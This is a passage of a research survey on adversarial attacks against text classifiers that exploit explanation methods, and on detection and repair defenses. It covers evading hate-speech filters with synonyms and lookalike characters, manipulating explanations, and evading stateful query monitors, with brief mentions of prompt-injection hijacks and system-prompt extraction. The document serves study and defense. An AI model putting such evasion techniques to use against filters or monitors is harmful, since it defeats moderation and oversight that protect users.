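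The results don't show how much LIME contributed. Testing that would require giving the same generator random words from each text and seeing whether its success rate fell. The texts also may not exploit the particular words the first classifier relied on. The hate-speech texts made with LIME fooled that classifier 30% of the time, but they fooled a second classifier, which wasn't used to make them, 55% of the time. HotFlip had the same two success rates, so the second classifier may simply have been easier to fool.

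The texts were somewhat useful for training. The researchers trained the hate-speech classifier further on 150 altered texts and tested it on HateCheck, a set of test cases for common weaknesses. Its F1 score rose from 55.0 to 56.7 with the texts made using integrated gradients, to 55.9 with LIME's and to 55.6 with TextFooler's. Gabriel and colleagues caution that it may be too simple to treat a single keyword as the cause of a decision, because a model's decision also depends on how words combine.

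### Do more explainable models break more easily?

Hate-speech filters are an obvious target for these attacks. People who want to post abuse have a reason to find out which words a filter reacts to, and readers may still understand the message when a slur is missing a letter. Kumbam, Syed and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience*, used LIME to find such words and concluded more broadly that models are easier to attack when their decisions are easier to explain.

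The researchers used two datasets. One contains 24,783 tweets, which people had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neutral messages. The other contains 39,565 comments with ratings from 7,912 people, which the researchers reduced to two labels. They trained three models on each dataset: a convolutional network, a recurrent network called an LSTM, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In that order, the models were 88%, 87% and 91% accurate on the tweets, and 96%, 96% and 97% accurate on the comments.

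Kumbam and colleagues used TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, to replace words that had high LIME scores with synonyms. They attacked only texts shorter than 100 characters, then ran LIME again on the altered texts. In one example, a small change made the LSTM label a tweet that still contained a slur as neither hateful nor offensive. LIME then gave every word in the tweet a low score for hate speech. The researchers took this as a sign that the attack had worked, but the low scores add little evidence of that, because LIME's scores for hate speech usually fall when the model stops predicting it.

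Names of groups can influence a filter's output much as slurs do. Kumbam and colleagues cite earlier research that found this, but didn't measure it themselves. An attacker can exploit it by disguising a group's name in a hateful message, or by adding the name to a harmless message to get that message removed.

The researchers removed punctuation and stop words, which are common words that many programs treat as carrying little meaning. This limits what the models could learn about context, because lists of stop words often include "not". The paper uses "Voldemort is not a good person" to show how negation confuses classifiers, but if they removed "not", the models would have received a sentence describing Voldemort as a good person.

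#### How the study measured explainability

Kumbam and colleagues measured a model's "degree of explainability" with LIME scores. For each text, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they are spread, and counted the share of words with a score above it:

$$\text{DoE} = \frac{1}{d}\,\big|\{\, i : b_i > \sigma_b \,\}\big|$$

Here $d$ is the number of words, $b_i$ is the LIME score of word $i$ and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation. According to the paper, a high value means that a few words determine the decision, so changing them should be enough to alter it.

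Simple examples show the opposite. Suppose some words in a ten-word text score 1 and the others 0.

| Words that score 1 | Standard deviation | Degree of explainability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |

The measure is lowest when a single word decides the label and highest when all ten contribute equally. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, because multiplying them all by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten. Real LIME scores are less tidy and include negative values, but the measure still counts how many words stand out, and a higher count usually means the decision is spread across more words.

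The study defines adversarial robustness as a model's accuracy under attack divided by its accuracy before the attack. A model whose accuracy drops from 90% to 45% has a robustness of 0.5. DistilBERT was the most robust, followed by the LSTM and the convolutional network. The convolutional network had the highest explainability, while DistilBERT's was low. Kumbam and colleagues concluded that explainable models are less robust because attackers can target the few words that decide the label.

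If the measure rises as a decision spreads across more words, then the convolutional network, which was the easiest model to attack, relied on the most words. That wouldn't fit the researchers' explanation, which requires the most vulnerable model to rely on the fewest.

Even with a better measure, three models are too few to establish the relationship. If explainability and robustness were unrelated, the two rankings of three models would still be exact opposites one time in six. The models also differ in other ways that could affect their robustness. DistilBERT had learned from large amounts of text before the researchers trained it on hate speech, and it processes context differently from the other two. Kumbam and colleagues mention both differences as possible reasons for its robustness, and these could explain it even if explainability had no effect.

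They also combined the two measures into "attack resilience", which is robustness divided by the degree of explainability. This builds the supposed trade-off into the result. If two models both have a robustness of 0.5 but their degrees of explainability are 0.1 and 0.3, their resilience scores are 5 and 1.7, even though the attack did equal damage to both. The final version of the study, by Kumbam, Syed and colleagues (2025), still presents such measures as a clear assessment of a model's vulnerabilities.

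A better test would compare texts on one classifier instead of comparing models, which would keep the architecture and training the same. For each text, researchers could measure how much of the total LIME score belongs to the top one or two words, then check whether the attack needs fewer changes when that share is high. Researchers would still have to account for the model's original confidence, since a label is easier to flip when that confidence is close to the decision boundary.

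## From 2022: changing an explanation while the label stays the same

An attacker who ranks words with LIME or SHAP assumes that the scores describe the model, and so does a moderator who uses them to see why a filter blocked a post. From 2022, several groups tested this assumption on text classifiers by searching for small edits that rearrange the word scores without changing the label. If two nearly identical texts get the same label but different explanations, at least one of the explanations looks doubtful.

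The idea came from image classification. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presented ADV², an attack that controls the label and the explanation together. It changes each pixel of an image $x$ by at most a small amount to minimize $\ell_{\text{prd}}(f(x), c) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{int}}(g(x), m)$. The first term is small when the network $f$ gives the attacker's target label $c$, and the second is small when the explanation $g(x)$ matches a map $m$ the attacker has chosen. With full access to two networks and four explanation methods, ADV² produced the target label for at least 96% of images, with explanations much like those of the original images. It also worked when the researchers chose a random patch as the target explanation. They concluded that an explanation describes only part of what a network does, so an attacker can control the label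 and the explanation separately.

### Synonyms that rearrange the scores

TextExplanationFooler, which Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced, works much like TextFooler but looks for the largest change in the explanation instead of the largest fall in confidence. It measures the change as

$$d = 1 - \frac{r + 1}{2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the word scores before and after the edit. The distance is 0 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together and 1 if they are exact opposites. The attack masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how much this changes the explanation. It then works down the ranking, tries up to 15 synonyms for each word, discards those that change the label and keeps the one with the largest $d$. The attacker needs to see the model's output and the explanation, but not the model's internals.

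Ivankay and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets and six kinds of network. They explained the predictions with gradients, integrated gradients and, where the network had them, attention weights. In every case, the attack lowered the correlation further than random synonyms did. In a news story about Romania's hopes for a US military base, it lowered the correlation to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the label "world" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

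One of the edits in that story replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton". A model may well treat the two politicians' names differently, so the new explanation could be correct for the new text. The researchers relied on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The score stayed above 0.7 in most cases, but such a measure can easily miss a change of name.

The researchers also randomized one step of the attack at a time. When the attack replaced words in random order but chose the best synonym for each, it did only slightly worse than the full version. When it kept the word ranking but chose synonyms at random, it did only slightly better than fully random edits. Choosing the right replacement mattered more than choosing the right word to replace, as Ren and colleagues had found for attacks on labels.

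Edits made against one model or explanation method also changed the scores from others, though less than a direct attack did. The researchers then listed the most frequent replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "whopping" for "great". An attacker can apply such a list without querying the victim model, and doing so still lowered the correlations. But a reader would notice ungrammatical replacements, such as "this cinematographic" for "this movie".

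### Five explanation methods under one attack

*Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, also published in 2022 by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, compared five explanation methods on film reviews, using BERT and a recurrent network. The attack replaces one, two or three words with substitutes from HowNet. It picks the substitute that changes the word ranking most while preserving the label. The table shows the results for BERT on short reviews after one replacement.

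| Method | Words whose rank changed | Rank correlation | Top five words that stayed in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79.9% | 0.80 | 3.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 86.8% | 0.71 | 3.45 |
| Deletion scores | 89.1% | 0.64 | 3.14 |
| Smoothed gradients | 92.9% | 0.55 | 2.92 |
| Gradient times word vector | 93.0% | 0.48 | 2.83 |

(Smoothed gradients are averages over several copies of the text with random noise added to the word vectors.)

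LIME was the most stable method and the plain gradient the least. The order stayed the same for both models, on longer reviews, and when the researchers picked at random which words to replace or took the substitutes from WordNet. They concluded that methods that alter the text are more stable than methods that use gradients, but in their table integrated gradients was more stable than deletion scores.

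The first column makes the methods look worse than they are because it counts every shift in rank equally. In most sentences, many words have scores near zero, and their ranks change easily. For someone looking for the deciding words, the number of top words that stay at the top matters more, and with LIME nearly four out of five did.

Four postgraduates rated how close in meaning the altered texts were to the originals, on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For BERT on short reviews, the average ratings were about 2.7 after one replacement and between 2.1 and 2.2 after three. Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that the meaning had not changed, but a rating near 2 means only medium similarity, so the results for one replacement are more convincing.

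This ranking of methods contradicts the findings of Yin and colleagues, who found gradients very stable and LIME unstable. This may be partly because the two studies scored gradients differently. Yin and colleagues used the size of the gradient, while Yang and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the word's vector, so replacing a word with one that has a different vector changes the score directly. LIME's stability also depends on how many altered texts it uses.

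### How much LIME varies without an attack

Because LIME removes words at random, two runs on the same text can return different scores. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this variation before running any attacks. They explained the same texts using 1,000 to 7,000 altered versions and compared the results with those from LIME's default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84.0% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82.0% for short sentences from a gender-bias dataset and 71.5% for IMDB reviews. Longer texts have more words to score, so LIME needs more altered versions to score them well.

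An earlier attack on LIME used only 500 altered versions of the text per explanation, which Burger and colleagues say greatly overstated LIME's instability. The random error in LIME's fit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of versions, so 500 versions would give about three times as much error as 5,000.

#### The XAIFooler attack

Burger and colleagues then built XAIFooler to find out whether chosen edits can move an explanation further than random sampling does. If $E(x)$ is LIME's ranking of the words in text $x$, XAIFooler looks for an altered text $x'$ that solves

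$$\min_{x'} \; \text{Sim}\big(E(x), E(x')\big)$$

under four constraints:

- The predicted label stays the same.
- An automatic measure of similarity in meaning stays above a threshold.
- The attack replaces no more than 10% of the words, with a minimum allowance of three for short texts. (The paper's appendix puts the limit at 20%.)
- The $k$ highest-ranked words stay in the text, with $k$ set to 5 for IMDB reviews, 3 for symptoms and 2 for the gender-bias sentences.

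The last constraint makes the test fairer. Replacing the top word always changes the explanation, because that word is no longer there to be scored.

XAIFooler sets aside these top words and common function words, then ranks the rest by deletion score, highest first. For each word, it tries replacements with a similar vector and the same part of speech. It keeps a replacement if the text still meets the constraints and LIME's new ranking is less similar to the original ranking than any found so far.

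To compare rankings, the attack uses rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list:

$$\text{RBO}(A, B) = (1 - p) \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

$A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ words of the two rankings, so the fraction is the share of words they have in common at that depth. $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value puts more weight on the first few places. Suppose two rankings contain the same five words and $p$ is 0.5. Swapping the top two words in one ranking lowers rank-biased overlap from 1 to 0.50, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.98 (counting the lists as identical beyond the fifth word). Kendall's rank correlation, a common alternative, is 0.80 in both cases. Rank-biased overlap can also compare lists that contain different words, which is necessary here because every replacement adds a new word.

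#### Gains over the baseline

Burger and colleagues tested XAIFooler on BERT and two related models with all three datasets. They used three measures of what happens to the top $k$ words:

- The absolute change is how far the words move in the ranking.
- The rank-correlation measure is 1 minus the correlation between the old and new order, with negative correlations counted as 0. It is 0 if the order stays the same.
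- The intersection is the share of words that remain in the top $k$.

The table averages the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Measure | LIME rerun on the same text | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 2.7 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Rank-correlation measure | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Intersection | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Compared with LIME's own variation on unchanged text, XAIFooler increased the absolute change by 128% and the rank-correlation measure by 101%, and reduced the intersection by 14.63%. But 73% of the top words were still in the top $k$ after the attack, compared with 85% when the text was unchanged. The baseline is needed because LIME moves the words by 2.7 on its own, so the edits explain only part of the absolute change of 6.1.

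Even the gain over the baseline may include some noise. XAIFooler runs LIME once for each candidate replacement and keeps the candidate with the most different ranking. If the replacements had no effect, this procedure would still select the runs in which random sampling shifted the ranking most. The published algorithm returns the explanation it recorded during the search. Running LIME several more times on each finished text would show how much of the change persists.

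The altered texts were also less natural, with two to four times the perplexity of the originals, and Burger and colleagues used a program instead of readers to judge meaning. In one of their examples, XAIFooler replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" in a patient's description of symptoms. The predicted diagnosis stayed the same, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to 11th place in the explanation's ranking. Both replacements look harmless, so a reader would find the drop hard to justify.

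In another example, from a hate-speech dataset, the attack changed "think" to "thinking" in a tweet that already contained "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, so after the edit its score for "thinking" covered two places in the text. Some of the rise may therefore be correct.

Few attackers who pay per query could afford XAIFooler. Explaining one IMDB review took 4,500 queries in these tests, so trying 20 replacements would take 90,000. The attack is more practical when the attacker runs a copy of the model or the service supplies the explanations.

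### Flipping the label while keeping the explanation

An attacker may also want the opposite, a wrong label with an explanation that looks normal. Someone who checks suspicious decisions by reading the highlighted words would then see nothing unusual. *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvChar, which produces this result by changing single characters in the text.

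AdvChar assumes that the service returns a label and an explanation. It ranks the words by their attribution scores and replaces a character in the top word with one that looks similar, such as changing "unexpected" to "unєxpected". The attack succeeds if the label flips. Otherwise, AdvChar keeps the edit and moves to the next word, but it gives up once the order of the scores has changed too much. The attack doesn't need confidence scores, so if a service hides them but shows word scores, an attacker can still use the word scores to choose which words to edit.

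*AdvChar*, the later version of the study by Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, reports tests on seven models: GPT-2, BERT, DistilBERT, Electra, CANINE, FNet and XLM-R. The researchers paired each with SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, which score words by their gradients. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Dataset | Explanation method | Attack success rate | Characters changed | Queries |
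|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | SHAP | 64.7% | 1.9 | 21 |
| Film reviews | Saliency maps | 73.4% | 2.1 | 61 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 69.6% | 1.7 | 18 |
| News topics | SHAP | 53.3% | 3.7 | 41 |
| News topics | Saliency maps | 69.0% | 2.1 | 259 |
| News topics | LIME | 74.6% | 1.8 | 34 |
| Yahoo questions | SHAP | 49.6% | 3.9 | 46 |
| Yahoo questions | Saliency maps | 63.9% | 2.6 | 293 |
| Yahoo questions | LIME | 78.3% | 2.1 | 40 |

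With LIME, about two character changes were enough on every dataset, while SHAP's rankings required up to four and led to fewer flips. The query counts presumably exclude the explanation methods' own queries, since LIME alone normally uses thousands.

On film reviews, TextFooler flipped 89% of BERT's labels, compared with 71% to 79% for AdvChar, but it changed about 18 characters per text. Much of AdvChar's success depends on lookalike characters. When the researchers converted these back to ordinary letters before classification, AdvChar's success rate on film reviews fell to 14% for BERT, 18% for DistilBERT and 22% for GPT-2.

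To compare explanations before and after the attack, Abdukhamidov and colleagues divided the number of words highlighted in both by the number highlighted in either. If two explanations highlight five words each and share four, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. On film reviews, AdvChar scored between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the model and explanation method, while TextBugger scored between 0.28 and 0.36. AdvChar's explanations therefore typically resemble the originals but don't match them exactly.

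This resemblance doesn't prove that the explanations are wrong. AdvChar stops at the first flip, so undoing its last edit restores the original label, and an explanation that still ranks the word it edited last highly may be right. But someone who sees the usual words highlighted may wrongly assume that the model used them in the usual way.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended joint attacks to measurements over time, such as heart recordings. With full access to the model, an attacker can choose both the wrong label it gives and the part of the recording that the explanation highlights. They warn that a stable explanation does not mean the decision is robust.

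### Why a ranking changes

A year before these text studies, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) objected to this kind of test in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. If an edit changes how the model reaches its decision, a faithful explanation must change too, but the test would count that change as a failure. The same six researchers, led by Yang, later wrote the comparison of five methods.

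Ju and colleagues argue that requiring the same label does little to rule this out. With two labels, a model choosing at random would give the same one half the time. An experiment they ran for a different purpose supports this. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage and then deleted the questions. The model still gave the same answer 64% of the time, though people would need the questions to answer.

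An explanation can change and still be correct, as a small edit to the invented review shows. In "Great acting saves dull plot", the deletion scores of "great" and "saves" are 0.22 and 0.18. Suppose that replacing "plot" with "story" lowers the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.78, and that deleting "great" then lowers it to 0.61, while deleting "saves" instead lowers it to 0.57. The new scores are 0.17 and 0.21, so "saves" now ranks above "great", while the label stays positive. Both rankings are correct because each matches how much the model's confidence falls when a word is deleted from that version of the review.

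A changed ranking can therefore come from random sampling, from a real change in the model's behavior or from an error in the explanation method. Telling these causes apart requires different experiments.

Rerunning an explanation method on the same text measures its sampling noise, as Burger and colleagues did with LIME. Deletion scores and plain gradients involve no random sampling, so sampling noise cannot change the explanations they produce.

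Deletion scores don't depend on a fitted formula either. In the test by Yang and colleagues, replacing one word lowered the rank correlation of BERT's deletion scores to 0.64. Noise or a poor fit can't explain that, so the model's response to missing words must have changed. It is less certain how much this reveals about the way the model reads a complete text, because texts with missing words may be unfamiliar inputs.

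LIME's rankings could change for any of the three reasons. In the symptom example, one could test this directly by deleting "joint" from both the original and the edited text. If the deletion lowers the confidence in the diagnosis as much in the edited text as in the original, the word's drop from third place to 11th in LIME's ranking is probably wrong. If it makes little difference in the edited text, the drop is probably accurate. Burger and colleagues don't report such a test, so their results show that the edits changed LIME's rankings, but not that the new rankings were wrong.

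The check should use more than one way of removing a word, because the way chosen can decide the result. Ju and colleagues could make any of three explanation methods score best by changing how their test altered the text.

Comparing several explanation methods on the same pair of texts gives further evidence of whether the model's behavior has changed, since a real change should show up in most of them. The edits that Ivankay and colleagues made against one method also disturbed the explanations from others. This fits a real change, although methods that use gradients could share a weakness. By contrast, AdvChar altered film reviews in ways that kept LIME's explanations stable, but SHAP's explanations before and after the edits had an overlap of only 0.11 to 0.14, so LIME's stable explanations had hidden a change that was visible with SHAP.

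The clearest test for an error in the explanation method would use a model whose deciding words are known. Researchers could train a classifier on texts in which one planted word determines the label, confirm that the classifier relies on that word, and then run the attacks. If the planted word lost its top rank in the explanation while still controlling the label, the explanation would be wrong.

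Attacks like TextFooler never update their word rankings, so how quickly a ranking goes out of date matters more to an attacker than what caused the change. In the test by Yang and colleagues, only 3.1 of BERT's top five words by deletion score stayed in the top five on average after a single replacement, or 3.5 when the attack chose the word to replace at random. They picked the most disruptive substitutes, so an ordinary attack probably changes the ranking less. Still, outdated rankings may be one reason why rescoring the words after every change helped in the comparison by Yoo and colleagues.

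## From 2022: using word scores to detect and repair altered texts

A service that receives a text altered by TextFooler can score its words the way the attacker scored the words of the original. From 2022, researchers used such scores to recognize altered texts and then to repair them. Liu and colleagues distinguish detection from two other defenses: cleaning every input before the model reads it, and training the model to withstand attacks. XAI-Attack and SP-Defense later used such training.

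### The trace an attack leaves

TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so the altered text often lies just past the decision boundary. In the altered version of the invented review, "Terrific acting rescues dull plot", the confidence in "positive" was 0.48. If the words' effects are additive, deleting "rescues" raises it to 0.53, which changes the label back to "positive". In the original review, no single deletion changed the label.

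Deleting "dull" from the altered review also restores the positive label, with a confidence of 0.59, although the attacker never changed that word. Deleting one word can flip the label of any text close to the decision boundary, including an unaltered review that mixes praise and complaint. A detector that looks for fragile labels will therefore raise some false alarms, and the word that flips the label isn't always one the attacker changed.

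Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) had already found a similar trace in images. In *ML-LOO*, they masked one pixel at a time, and the deletion scores varied more in attacked images than in ordinary ones. They flagged an image if the middle half of its scores covered too wide a range. This worked poorly when an attack had made the model very confident in the wrong label, so they also measured how masking affected units in the network's middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remained.

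### Detecting attacks by removing words

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, replace each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and calculate its "word-level differential reaction", or WDR:

$$\text{WDR}(w) = f_{y^*}(x \text{ without } w) - \max_{y \neq y^*} f_y(x \text{ without } w)$$

Here $y^*$ is the label the model gave the full text, and $f_y$ is the model's raw score for label $y$, before it converts the scores to confidences. WDR is the score for $y^*$ minus the highest score for any other label, both computed without the word, so a negative value means that removing the word changes the label.

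In one example, an attack on a negative film review changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the model labeled the result positive.

| Word removed | WDR in the original | WDR in the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either substitute restores the negative label. Removing "absolutely", which the attack left alone, now takes away most of the lead.

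The detector receives the WDR scores sorted by size, without the words, and uses a set of small decision trees to predict whether the text has been attacked. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of which PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT. They tested it on other attacks and datasets without retraining. Their baseline, FGWS, replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the model's confidence drops. The F1 score in the table reflects both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

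| Texts | Attack | F1, WDR | Altered texts caught, WDR | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | PWWS (used in training) | 92.1 | 94.2% | 89.5 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3% | 86.0 |
| IMDB | IGA, a genetic search | 88.5 | 95.5% | 83.8 |
| IMDB | BAE, with substitutes from BERT | 88.0 | 96.3% | 65.6 |
| News topics | PWWS | 93.1 | 96.1% | 89.5 |
| News topics | BAE | 81.0 | 95.4% | 55.8 |
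| Short film reviews | PWWS | 74.1 | 85.1% | 78.9 |
| Short film reviews | BAE | 68.5 | 82.2% | 29.4 |

On IMDB, the detector caught unseen attacks at least as often as the one it was trained on. It had more difficulty with short reviews, because one or two words often determine a single sentence's label even without an attack. The published figures imply that the detector flagged roughly a third of the unaltered short reviews in the PWWS test.

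Training on short reviews doesn't solve this. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) trained a separate WDR detector for each dataset and tested it on equal numbers of original texts and texts altered by PWWS, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detectors were 92% to 94% accurate on news and 80% to 88% on IMDB, but 56% to 77% on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

Such balanced tests also understate the problem of false alarms in real use. At its standard threshold on IMDB reviews, Mosca and colleagues' detector caught 95.2% of altered texts and wrongly flagged 10.5% of unaltered ones. If one incoming review in a hundred is altered, the detector would raise about 95 correct alarms and 1,040 false ones per 10,000 reviews. Lowering the threshold to catch 98.4% of altered texts raises the false-alarm rate to 17.7%.

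Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, found a similar problem with a simpler alarm, which goes off when a language model's confidence in its label is low. They tested it on texts in which an attacker had planted a note to change the label. On news, a hijacked answer had lower confidence than a normal one in 92% to 93% of random pairs. But when set to a false-alarm target of 5%, the alarm missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks that used a plain note.

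### Detecting attacks with SHAP values

In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on SHAP values instead. They cut or padded each text to 100 words and calculated one value per word for each label, so a news story with four possible topics had 400 values. They attacked a recurrent network and used PWWS to produce all the altered texts.

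The best detectors had F1 scores of 96 on IMDB, 94 on Yelp, 91 on news topics and 77 on short film reviews. FGWS had scored 77 on IMDB and 63 on the short reviews. The Yelp result is the least certain because the researchers tested on only a fifth of that dataset's 940 texts.

When Huber and colleagues plotted the SHAP values for news stories, the unaltered stories formed four clusters, one for each topic, while most altered stories fell into a single separate cluster. This suggests that altered texts share a pattern whatever their topic. The researchers tested only one attack, PWWS, so it's unclear whether other attacks produce the same pattern.

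Detectors had mixed results on datasets they weren't trained on. A detector trained on Yelp scored 71 on IMDB and 66 on short film reviews. One trained on IMDB scored 56 on the short reviews, and one trained on the short reviews scored 42 on IMDB, where guessing would give about 50. WDR may transfer better because it sorts its scores. The SHAP detector receives its scores in text order, so it can learn patterns tied to particular positions.

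### Repairing the text

Detecting an attack doesn't reveal the correct label, so *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines a detector with a repair step. The detector scores each word with four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, and small neural networks use the scores to predict whether the text was altered. If they flag the text, TextShield replaces each word whose gradient score exceeds a threshold with its most common synonym, then classifies the repaired text.

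In their main tests, Shen and colleagues trained the detector without examples of the attack being tested. On IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, the defense raised BERT's accuracy from 28.0% to 86.5%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.3% to 88.3%. On news topics, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 89.5% for altered stories and fell from 94.6% to 94.0% for unaltered ones. Replacing rare words instead of high-scoring ones lowered accuracy on altered texts by 7 to 11 points, so the word scores helped find what needed repair. The detector did less well against attacks that rewrite whole sentences, with F1 scores of 77 to 81.

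In *ExplainableGuard*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a language model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, to both detect and repair altered texts. They prompted it to look for odd characters and misspellings, then for unusual synonyms and insertions, strange sentence structure and shifts in meaning. The model classifies the text as altered or unaltered, writes a cleaned version and gives a short reason for its changes.

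The target model was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the altered texts came from PromptAttack, which has a language model write them. ExplainableGuard reduced the average attack success rate on three short-text tasks from 37.27% to 24.21%. Against a stronger version of the attack with worked examples, it reduced the rate from 42.87% to 24.31%. On IMDB, the rate fell from 38.71% to 30.11%. Guan and colleagues don't report how often the system rewrites unaltered texts, which matters because some of its repairs are drastic. In one review, it changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie" because the rest of the review was positive.

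They didn't test whether the written reasons were faithful. Two people rated the reasons for 40 successful repairs, and clarity averaged 4.09 out of 5 when the model reasoned step by step, compared with 2.99 when it didn't. At least one rater would have trusted the system in use for 72.5% of the texts with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 42.5% without it. These ratings measure whether the reasons convince a reader. Some of the published reasons look wrong. When an attack changed "goal" to "gaol" in a question, the model explained that the misspelling was probably meant to get past keyword filters. The attack was meant to change GPT-3.5's judgment of whether two questions mean the same thing. Putting each flagged word back into the cleaned text and checking whether the wrong label returns would be a simple test of faithfulness.

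### Making queries less useful

A defender can also limit the number of queries to try to stop the attacker from learning which words matter. Guo and colleagues found that this sharply reduces TextFooler's success. Attackers have responded by using fewer queries. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reuses information from earlier queries and reports results several times better than competing attacks under a tight limit.

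If a service returns labels without confidences, attackers can't calculate most deletion scores, but they can still remove several words at once or, like AdvChar, use any word scores the service displays. They may also get a confidence from a language model by asking how confident it is, as *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) demonstrates.

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvFooler, a defense that still returns the model's confidences but makes them unreliable by adding a little random noise at every layer. Each deletion score then varies randomly around its true value, so the attacker may rank the wrong words highest. On IMDB, TextFooler's success against BERT fell from 87% to 47%, and its average number of queries rose from 439 to 2,759. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by only 0.2 points. A label-only attack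 succeeded 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 38% without the defense.

*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) introduces Sample Shielding, which classifies up to 100 random samples of a text, each containing 30% of it, and takes a majority vote. Most samples miss some of the attacker's changes. In a 40-word text with four altered words, a sample of 12 words contains all four less than 1% of the time. Sampling words raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler from 1% to 74%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 91% to 87%. Sampling whole sentences raised accuracy on the altered reviews to 78% and kept it at about 91% on unaltered ones.

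### Recognizing a series of similar queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for a series that appears to be building an attack. They also devised "query blinding", a class of attacks that evades this defense. *Blacklight* (2020) recognizes similar images by comparing short fingerprints, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports an attack that evades it.

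Honest users also send similar queries, such as successive frames from a security camera, so a stricter monitor catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper bounds on the detection rate in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes part of the problem to comparing queries one pair at a time, which also makes evasion easier.

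Most of this work concerns images. Deletion queries should be easy to recognize in text, since each is the same text with a different word missing. Rusert and Srinivasan consider them so easy to notice that they expect a realistic attacker to query a copy of the model instead, so that the service receives only the finished text. In general, though, text is harder to monitor. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that attackers can reword queries freely and spread them over many accounts, while ordinary users of language models often send similar requests.

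The closest test on text covers a different attack, in which someone tries to extract a language-model application's hidden instructions. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a monitor called AdvGuard that links each query to the most similar earlier one and classifies the resulting network. It caught 91% to 100% of attack queries in mixed traffic and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the others. The researchers assumed an attacker uses a single session, so the results don't cover attacks spread over several accounts. They also don't show how well AdvGuard would recognize deletion queries sent to a classifier.

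### Costs and attackers who know the defense

An attacker pays for queries only during an attack, while a defender has to check every incoming text.

| Defense | Extra work per incoming text | Tested on attackers who know of it |
|---|---|---|
| WDR detector | one model run per word | only for false alarms |
| SHAP detector | one SHAP explanation, time not reported | no |
| TextShield detector | about 60 ms (BERT itself takes 20–30 ms) | no |
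| ExplainableGuard | a long answer from a language model | no |
| AdvFooler | 2.6% more running time | no |
| Sample Shielding | 30 to 100 model runs | yes |
| AdvGuard | 33 ms | yes, within one session |

For an average IMDB review, WDR needs 215 extra runs of the model, about as many as an attacker needs to rank the words. TextShield avoids these runs by using gradients, which the defender can calculate because it owns the model. Guan and colleagues consider ExplainableGuard too slow for services that handle many texts in real time.

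Mosca and colleagues left for future work the study of attacks designed to evade WDR. They expect new attacks to spread their effect over more words, so that removing one word no longer restores the original label. Such an attack would have to change more of the text, which would make it harder to preserve the meaning.

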